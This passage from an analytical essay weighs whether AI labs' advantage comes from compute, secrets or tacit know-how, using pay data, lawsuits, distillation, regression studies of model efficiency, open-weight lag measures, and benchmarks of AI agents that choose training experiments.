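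The gaps between companies persist even though all this movement should make know-how less scarce. Much of the know-how may belong to teams, so that hiring one member doesn't transfer it. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that teams are important, but their evidence comes from science in general, where papers by larger groups have more impact. The gaps could also come from something researchers can't take with them, such as chips.

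### What a high wage can show

The same essay mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Chinese companies pay their top specialists up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year. The obvious explanation is that these people know something very hard to get elsewhere. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reprints a June 2025 Wall Street Journal passage in which a researcher described the "tribal knowledge" of the few who understand AI best. The article called this knowledge almost impossible to replicate, though a researcher in that market has an interest in saying so.

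A high wage shows that the buyer expects a lot of value, and much of that value can come from the size of the buyer's budget. Suppose a company spends K a year on AI and a new employee makes that spending more productive by a fraction g. The employee is then worth up to g × K a year. Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), so K is about $200 billion. The $250 million offer comes to $62.5 million a year, and it pays for itself if

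g = 62.5 million / 200 billion ≈ 0.03%

A person who improves Meta's results by 0.03% need not be much better than the next candidate. The Apertus recipe cut the number of tokens needed by at least 30%, an improvement about a thousand times as large, although on a far smaller budget. To a company spending $20 million, the person who made the 0.03% improvement would be worth only $6,250 a year. We would therefore expect extraordinary pay if skill differences were small and compute budgets enormous, so such pay can't be used to determine whether skill or compute is scarcer.

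It is also hard to tell from the pay what the employer is buying. A researcher may be good at keeping runs stable, or at judging which of 50 ideas deserves a large experiment. That second skill is research judgement, and it would be just as valuable if training were easy. A new employee may also know a rival's secrets. If Aschenbrenner is right that many of these fit into a short conversation, a company that wanted only the secrets would have little reason to spread the pay over four years, but it might do so if it also wanted to keep the person away from competitors. The hire's value would then lie partly in the rival's loss, even if the researcher accomplished nothing.

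Some of the pay compensates researchers for not being allowed to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite studies in which people accept about 20% less pay for industrial research jobs that allow publication. At that rate, somebody who would accept $800,000 in such a job would want about $1 million in one that forbids it. According to Axios, other researchers are hurrying to earn what they can because they expect AI systems to take over more of their work.

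Headlines about AI hiring focus on researchers and rarely mention the engineers who monitor clusters overnight. If running the hardware were the main limit on training, one would expect famous bidding wars for those engineers too.

### Secrets in court

Companies also sue over departing staff. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about Grok before leaving to join OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, which called the case harassment. Apple is now suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Such information would be a secret rather than tacit know-how, because a candidate could pass it on in an interview.

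Lawsuits are bound to make secrets look more important than know-how, because a plaintiff has to point to something specific. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, describe the typical claim, in which an employee takes model-related secrets in the last days of a job, hides the copying and goes straight to a competitor. An employer can use logs to show that someone downloaded a file, but would struggle to sue over a former employee's good sense of when to stop a run, which no log records. The number of lawsuits therefore doesn't indicate whether secrets or know-how matter more.

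The lawyers' main remedy is for companies to let each employee see only the data, code and systems the job requires. This may also limit the know-how a competitor gains by hiring one of those employees, who will have seen less of the whole.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A newcomer can also catch up by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Its engineers send the stronger model many thousands of questions or tasks, keep the answers that pass some check, and train their own model to produce similar ones. They don't need to know how the other company made its model.

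In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

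Both sides have an interest in their answer, but the cost of distillation gives some idea of its limits. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens of a rival's answers cost $10,000, which is trivial for a company teaching a finished base model to reason or use tools. Fifteen trillion tokens, enough for a pretraining run like that of Apertus, would cost $150 million. Distillation is therefore a cheap substitute for skill in designing the later stages of training, where a newcomer would otherwise have to learn by experiment what good answers look like, but it does not help keep a long pretraining run stable.

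Published methods and chips must also account for part of the catching up. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to getting less out of their data. DeepSeek was trying to reduce this disadvantage through research. Liang also said that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that raising money had never been a problem.

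## Comparing models trained with similar compute

Liang's factor of four was one founder's estimate. Outsiders can try to measure such differences by comparing models' test scores with the compute used to train them. If two companies use the same amount of compute and one gets a much better model, know-how is one possible explanation.

### Falcon and Llama 2

An early pair comes from 2023. Falcon-180B, made by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released about two months earlier, learned from 2 trillion. The usual formula gives

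Falcon-180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Llama 2 70B: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

so Falcon used 4.5 times as much compute. Its advantage over Llama 2 was small, though. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, wrote that it "significantly outperforms" Google's older PaLM, but only that it "improves upon" Llama 2.

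Differences in training data, rather than in the engineers' know-how, may explain the result. Falcon's text came mostly from the web, and Meta did not disclose Llama 2's training data. Although the models were released at similar times, the larger one may also reflect older ideas, because a team has to settle its design and data before a long run starts.

Developers also want different things from their models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wanted Apertus to serve many languages and comply with European law, and a test in English measures little of either. Other developers train small models on far more text than is efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models with public parameters were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as a standard 2022 rule recommends. Such a model looks wasteful in a comparison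 of training compute, even if its developer made no mistake.

### Pairs from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes compute estimates beside the scores.

| Model | Release | Compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 380 | 137.7 |
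| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 | 137.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 | 130.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7, from Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

The closest match in the spring of 2025 is the updated DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, released less than two weeks apart. DeepSeek's model scored 6.6 points higher with a fifth less compute. But the original DeepSeek-V3, which has the same recorded compute as the update, was only 2.5 points ahead of Scout. So most of the gap came from changes DeepSeek made to the model between December and March, and pretraining skill can explain at most the other 2.5 points.

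Comparing models by training compute can mislead when their total parameter counts differ. Meta's Maverick scored higher than its Scout model with about half the compute. Both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Maverick has 400 billion in total and Scout has 109 billion. The compute formula counts only the parameters used for each token, although the rest also give a model more room to store what it learns.

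By winter, three Chinese companies had trained models with similar compute that scored within four points of one another. Epoch's uncertainty range for each score is about nine points wide, so the data give no reason to think that one of the three companies was more skilled. Scores differed more over time than between companies. DeepSeek's rose nine points between March and December with 1.3 times the compute, partly because the newer model reasons step by step before it answers.

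Most surprisingly, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 used over a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored at most two points higher than the updated version of DeepSeek-V3. Experienced teams made both models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and its successor as probably inefficient for their size. DeepSeek's advantage, which may have been know-how, better data or help from other companies' models, seems to have made up for a great deal of compute.

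### A regression on 809 models

Comparing only two models leaves too many possible explanations for the difference between them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson at MIT, instead uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The paper excludes models that reason at length before answering, because nobody publishes how much compute that reasoning uses.

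Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. If y is a model's score as a fraction and C its training compute, the equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + company + model

The left side is the log-odds of the score. It is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so the equation cannot predict scores above 100%. The constant a sets the starting level, and b is the gain from ten times more compute. The period term has one value for each of three spans of time and captures progress shared by the whole field. The company term has one value for each of ten major developers and for groups of other large, medium and small ones. It measures how much better a developer's models do than small developers' models with equal compute and similar release dates. The model term captures whatever the other terms do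 not explain.

The regression gives b as 0.79. To express another effect as a compute factor, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score equally:

compute factor = 10^(effect / b)

Microsoft's effect is 1.41, so its factor is 10^(1.41 / 0.79), or about 60. Nvidia's effect is slightly higher. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 gives a factor of 2.3. Progress shared by the field accounted for a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last.

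These factors affect test scores less than their size suggests. A score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Ten times more compute adds 0.79, which raises the score to about 49%. From the same 30%, Microsoft's factor adds 1.41 and raises the score to about 64%, while DeepSeek's raises it only to about 36%. Falcon used 4.5 times more compute than Llama 2, so by the same equation it should have scored about 42% where Llama 2 scored 30%.

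Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32%, and 47% remains unexplained. Among 122 models from the major developers, compute explains 45%. Company effects explain 14 to 34%, depending on the sample, though the paper's introduction gives 14 to 18%. A company's identity therefore matters, but less than compute in the full sample, and less than differences between individual models.

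The best model of each period depended on compute even more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute, and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two, far more than any company's factor. They therefore conclude that no company is likely to keep the lead without better access to chips.

That conclusion describes how the frontier moved over two years, and it doesn't show that compute explains the gap between two companies at one moment. If every leading laboratory increases its compute 5,000-fold, the increase will explain nearly all of their progress but won't explain why some are ahead of others.

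### Why DeepSeek's factor is so low

A company that came close to GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the compute should not have one of the lowest factors in the study. Part of the explanation seems to be a counting problem. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8, or about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, 19 times Epoch AI's figure. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, but it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting them all gives

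6 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵

which nearly matches the paper. Counting only those in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is Epoch's figure.

If the regression overstated the compute of every DeepSeek model 18-fold, the company's true factor would be about 41 instead of 2.3. This is an upper limit, because some of DeepSeek's models use all their parameters, and other companies' mixture-of-experts models may need the same correction. The published factor is also imprecise, since DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 has a standard error of 0.22 and could easily be zero. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are barely larger than their standard errors, so the study provides little evidence about the companies that people most often credit with secret techniques.

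The ranking also depends on which models one compares. The paper gives separate results for the 61 largest models from major developers. Dividing the difference between each company's effect and DeepSeek's by the gain from compute shows how efficient that company was relative to DeepSeek.

| Company | All 809 models | 61 largest from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 5.9 | 7.0 |
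| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Alibaba | 3.1 | 0.18 |
| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.14 |

Among large models, Microsoft's enormous efficiency lead over DeepSeek almost disappears, and Meta goes from twice as efficient as DeepSeek to a seventh as efficient. Microsoft's high average came mainly from its small models, so it is little evidence of who could train a frontier model.

The compute estimates also affect the conclusion about the frontier. GPT-4.5's log-odds are 2.5 higher than Llama 2's. The regression attributes a gain of 2.9 to compute and a loss of 0.4 to GPT-4.5's own inefficiency. It assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained with 10^27.6 operations, ten times Epoch's estimate. With Epoch's figure and the same coefficient, compute would contribute 2.1, still most of the gain. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73%, which is 1.8 higher than Llama 2 in log-odds, with about four times the compute. Compute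 contributes only 0.47 of that gain, or about a quarter. These calculations are rough, because correcting all the data would change the coefficient too, but they show that a company could get close to the frontier in 2024 mostly by means other than adding compute.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that compute estimates for proprietary models are uncertain. They repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on one website's estimates, and compute remained the main driver. That check doesn't address the compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which stayed at 10^25.8 when the model became the top one in the reduced sample.

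### What else a company effect contains

Even a perfectly measured company effect would reflect more than know-how. The paper mentions high-quality datasets, fine-tuning strategies and teacher models alongside engineering skill. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, are known for training on textbook-like material written by other AI models. Any gain from that material would be included in the company effect along with the gain from a well-chosen learning rate.

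Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how a model's recorded compute can leave out the compute used to train its teacher. It is the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on the test, and its recorded compute is 10^21.4 operations, a fiftieth of what the first such model needed. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The recorded figure matches the retraining alone. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 300 times as much compute, none of which is counted for Minitron in the regression. The technique is useful, but building Minitron with it required training the larger model first.

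The regression also leaves out experiments. It counts only the compute used to train the released model, but Epoch AI points out that most of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments. Suppose two companies each use 10 units of compute on a final run, but one first uses 90 units to test recipes and the other uses 10. If the first company gets a better model, the regression would attribute the difference to a secret technique, although it came from the extra compute used for testing. Data on the final run alone can't separate know-how from compute.

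Some companies may also target particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard mathematics problems, the spread between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. Some developers could have targeted MMLU-Pro too. Developers themselves reported some of the 87 scores taken from that test's leaderboard.

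Finally, most of the 809 entries are not separate pretraining runs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 770 entries come from 211 base models. If somebody adapts Llama and uploads the result, the regression assigns that model Meta's pretraining token count. Much of the variation therefore reflects what people did after pretraining, and many of the small developers in the comparison never pretrained anything.

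### Large differences inside one company

The 41-fold figure compares a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency with one at the 10th, after adjusting for company and period. It is nearly as large as the gap between Microsoft and the small developers. If a laboratory could depend on its know-how, its models should vary less in efficiency.

The spread could also reflect skill that belongs to particular teams inside a company or depends on who was there that year. The regression would miss this because it gives each company one fixed value for the whole period. One would also expect large, unpredictable differences if nobody fully understood the work. The GPT-4.5 team's vote on the cause of its bug suggests that even very experienced engineers don't fully understand it.

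The spread may have simpler explanations than these readings. A company that releases a general model, a programming model and a model for Chinese will look inconsistent on a test of general knowledge in English. Errors in counting compute also create a spread. If the compute figures for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models are 18 times too high and those for its other models are right, the company will appear to vary 18-fold in efficiency even if it doesn't vary at all. The spread is evidence that a company's name is a poor guide to the efficiency of its next model, but it isn't evidence for or against tacit skill.

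### The runs nobody released

The most serious gap in all these comparisons is that they leave out failed runs. Suppose two companies each have enough compute for four large runs. One completes all four and releases four models, while the other abandons two runs and releases two models of the same quality. The regression gives both companies the same factor, though the second used twice as much compute for each model it released.

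Selective release can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the careful company's four models all score 40%, while the other company's four models score 20%, 30%, 45% and 55%. The second company's average is lower, but if it releases only its two best models, outsiders will see an average of 50% and conclude that it has the better recipe.

If know-how mainly prevents failures, this method will miss it almost completely. It also misses training that a team throws away during a successful run. Hugging Face's extra 58% of computing time for SmolLM3 and Marin's discarded trillion tokens don't appear in a calculation based on the final model's parameters and tokens. A company with many abandoned runs can look identical to one with none, even though the claim that know-how is scarce predicts that difference.

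### How much better methods have been worth

Studies of algorithmic progress show how large an advantage is plausible. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model trained a year later would need about a third of the compute to perform equally well. The MIT regression implies a similar pace, with a factor of 7.5 over the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of its first and last periods, or a halving about every 7 months.

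Most of those gains may come from a few published ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the total improvement since 2012, which earlier work had put at 22,000-fold. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped.

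Most of the remainder depended on scale. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. In models of up to 29 million parameters, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of 2023 and attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and 3.7 to a better balance between parameters and data. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88% of the improvement they could account for. The extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude, and they cite work by Whitfill that would cut the original 22,000 by about a factor of ten.

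Both of the big improvements appeared in public papers, so neither gave any company a lasting secret. The second corrected an expert mistake, an influential 2020 rule that allocated too much compute to larger models and too little to data, partly because the experiments behind it used small models. A mistake that most of the field shares doesn't show up as a company effect, because it affects everyone's models equally.

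These results also make it hard to attribute a company factor of 60 to skill. Drawing on other papers, Gundlach and colleagues estimate gains of at most 3-fold from better data selection and 1.7-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and both estimates are very uncertain. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, carefully tuning a single learning rate gave a factor of two. Reaching 60 would take an implausible number of such advantages, all kept from competitors and none overlapping. Teacher models, uncounted compute and training data that resembles the test are more likely to explain most of it. A lasting advantage of two to five times is much easier to believe, and would still be worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on chips.

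### How far behind open models are

Developers can also be compared by how long followers take to match the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a proprietary model first reaches a score to when the public can first download an equally good model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, 93 days had passed since a proprietary model first reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

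The lag depends on the test.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6–7 months |
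| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 3 months for the leader |

The third row is from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British government's AI testing body. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The longer lags on hacking and furniture suggest that the followers do best on tests that everyone prepares for. The change from three months to four on Epoch's index may mean little, because Epoch revises its scores. In October 2025 it described seven points as roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but by May 2026 its table showed a gap of less than three points.

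A lag in months can be turned into a rough compute factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of leading models grew 4.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' rate of progress adds a factor of 2.8, so the frontier advances as if compute grew 11.6-fold a year. A lag of 93 days is then worth

11.6^(93/365) ≈ 1.9

and Amazon's 177 days about 3.3. These growth rates come from earlier years and may be too low for 2026.

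Moonshot is surprisingly close behind the leaders if it has far less compute than they do. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. If Moonshot's disadvantage is also tenfold but its models are only a factor of two behind in effective compute, it must be using each unit of compute about five times as efficiently. Epoch guesses that training on stronger models' outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold, which could explain most of this difference. Copying published methods also takes less compute than discovering them. The short lag is therefore evidence against a large stock of know-how that only the leaders have, but it doesn't show that the followers could lead equally well.

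Amazon trails Moonshot by about three months, which is harder to explain by compute because Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres. It could be short of experienced people or good data, or it could have given Ergo only a small share of its chips. Knowing Ergo's training compute would help to decide between these explanations, though the comparison would still have all the problems of the one between Falcon and Llama 2.

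### What a better study would record

To measure know-how, researchers would have to track training runs from launch, because waiting for a release would leave out the runs that failed. Before each launch, the team training the model would write down its forecast of the final loss. The researchers would then record whether the run finished, how close its loss came to the forecast, and how many GPU-hours went into restarts, discarded training and earlier experiments. Before any fine-tuning, they would measure the base model's prediction error on newly written text that no developer could have collected. They would have to calculate the error per character, since companies split text into tokens differently. They would also record the use of teacher models and synthetic data separately.

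Some of these records already exist. Lockwood's data on about two dozen production runs at Microsoft show that a cloud provider can see when its customers' jobs start and stop, including unannounced ones. The provider can't see the loss, so the developers would have to provide it.

Even these records would show only that some companies are better at training than others. To find out whether the advantage lies in people, researchers could follow engineers who change jobs, as economists do to separate workers' contributions from employers'. Engineers take secrets with them as well as skill, but this is less of a problem with DeepSeek, which publishes many of its methods. If the companies that hired the four core researchers who left DeepSeek improve their next models more than rivals who have only read its papers, the published methods can't be the reason. With only four people and a few models,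 though, one lucky run could produce the same result.

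## Tests of whether AI systems can supply the know-how

A company that can't hire experienced engineers may be able to use an AI agent instead, a model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. Training seems to suit agents because software logs thousands of measurements at every step, the loss is a single number that should fall, and checkpoints let an agent undo most mistakes. Programs such as ByteRobust already restart jobs by fixed rules. An agent would have to make the decisions people still make, such as which experiment to run next and whether a strange curve matters.

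### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it programs. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets their results. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100 GPU. An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks include selecting data, pretraining and fine-tuning. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

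They did publish one task that they had left out of the test. The model is given about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a network with 33.5 million parameters. Each language counts equally in the score, and an equal split would give each about 55.5 million tokens. But there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the network would train on them 4.6 times, slightly more than the four passes after which repeating data helps less. The model must decide whether to accept that much repetition, how strictly to filter the 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese, and what learning rate to use. Developers of large models make the same kinds of decisions, although the Apertus run needed about 60 million times as much compute as one training run in this task.

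The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

for reaching the same score. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two attempted each task, and the better or best attempt set the standard. Each model made six attempts per task.

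GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, and Opus 4.8 had 0.84. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone made almost no difference. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they need less and less compute to match an expert. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

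None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts' submissions, and most of the models' better ones, combined published methods. A newcomer's training recipe usually does the same, so the lack of invention should matter less to a company catching up than to one trying to pull ahead.

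### Where people still judge better

The strongest experts began by measuring how much their scores varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. An operator could probably correct this with a one-sentence instruction.

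Teaching an agent to predict results without running the experiment is harder, but a team that can afford only one large run needs this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. Assuming that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608 on their scale, and chance alone accounted for at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

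The tests also gave models a reliable score to improve. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had worked with the score. But operators often lack a reliable score, as SmolLM3's engineers did when the loss looked normal despite the faulty random seed.

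Agents seem weaker still at choosing which problem to work on, a skill *TasteVal* doesn't test. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse on concrete methods. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates what researchers will do, so it would penalise a good idea that nobody else had.

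### From a day's work to a three-month run

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

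Half the time is far too seldom for someone in charge of a run that costs millions. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon comes from a logistic curve fitted to successes and failures. Such a curve can have the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the horizon and k the steepness of the curve. With a horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative k of 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of only 16 minutes.

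The horizons are uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time barely changed. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

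Laboratories' own figures are much lower than forecasts based on such tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier than test tasks.

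Comparing a training run's length with the 27-hour horizon is misleading, because an operator spends most of a run waiting, and the work consists of many short decisions. By that comparison, a three-month run lasts 2,160 hours, 80 times the horizon, and horizons would reach that length in just under two years at one doubling every 3.6 months. The work is difficult because the decisions depend on one another and their results may appear weeks later. If a run needs six important decisions and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all six right only 26% of the time.

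Human operators make mistakes too. Marin's engineers tried several remedies that failed before QK-Norm worked, and checkpoints limited how much training they lost to each failure. An agent with the same checkpoints could also recover from most errors. The dangerous errors are those nobody notices, such as a learning rate that is too low from the first step. None of these tests put an agent in charge of a large run, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would miss such an error.

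### Agents at work inside laboratories

The best evidence on agents doing real training work is private. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including figures on pretraining, and interviewed its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card it published with Opus 5.5.

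These estimates cover research as a whole and don't separate agents that watch runs or tune settings from agents that write ordinary code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes that some of what it knows about this work could be written down in a report and would help a competitor.

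METR also ran a small public experiment, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave people eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI model to help, the experiment measured the benefit of a better model and didn't test whether a novice could now replace an expert.

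People disagree about how far agents can automate the writing of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Some expect rapid automation because speed is easy to measure, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for faster code. The person who told Dwarkesh about failed training runs doubted this, arguing that Nvidia has the world's best kernel engineers and they still took a long time to write fast code for its Blackwell chips. A commenter replied that the engineers had probably done most of that work by hand, before strong models existed. If so, the delay shows that the work is hard for people but is poor evidence about what agents can do now.

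### Learning rules from what experts do

Models could also help by turning one person's skill into guidance for another. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with mathematics tutoring for children in the first five years of school. They used 700 short conversations that each ended with a pupil's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each mistake. They gave examples to GPT-4o, which wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

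They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. Some saw the model's steps, some saw three steps that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and some had no guidance. Each group had 85 to 99 people. The model's steps, which were drawn from real conversations, narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the steps from the interviews did. The model had mainly picked up how experts phrase their replies. GPT-4o also scored replies for usefulness, warmth and sounding human, and eight experienced tutors rated 40 conversations to check its scoring. The study did not test whether pupils learned from the replies.

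Operators of training runs make far fewer decisions, and their logbooks don't record what a second engineer would have done. A laboratory could collect better data by showing several experienced engineers the same few hundred saved alarms and asking each whether to wait, rewind or change a setting. The laboratory would also have to test some answers by restarting from checkpoints, because a model that learns from experts also learns their mistakes. Such a model would have learned from Moonshot's engineers, for example, the mistaken belief that QK-Norm can't work with Kimi K2's attention design.

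Some of the skill may also be lost in writing the rules. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict people's judgements from written criteria and programs with models trained directly on past judgements. In software engineering, for example, the models predicted which code changes a project would accept, and the written criteria missed 8 to 28% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. The paper doesn't claim that all of this is tacit knowledge. But the result suggests that an agent trained on examples could have skill that nobody has written down, as in Collins's idea of a turnkey device that does the skilled part itself.

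### Who would benefit

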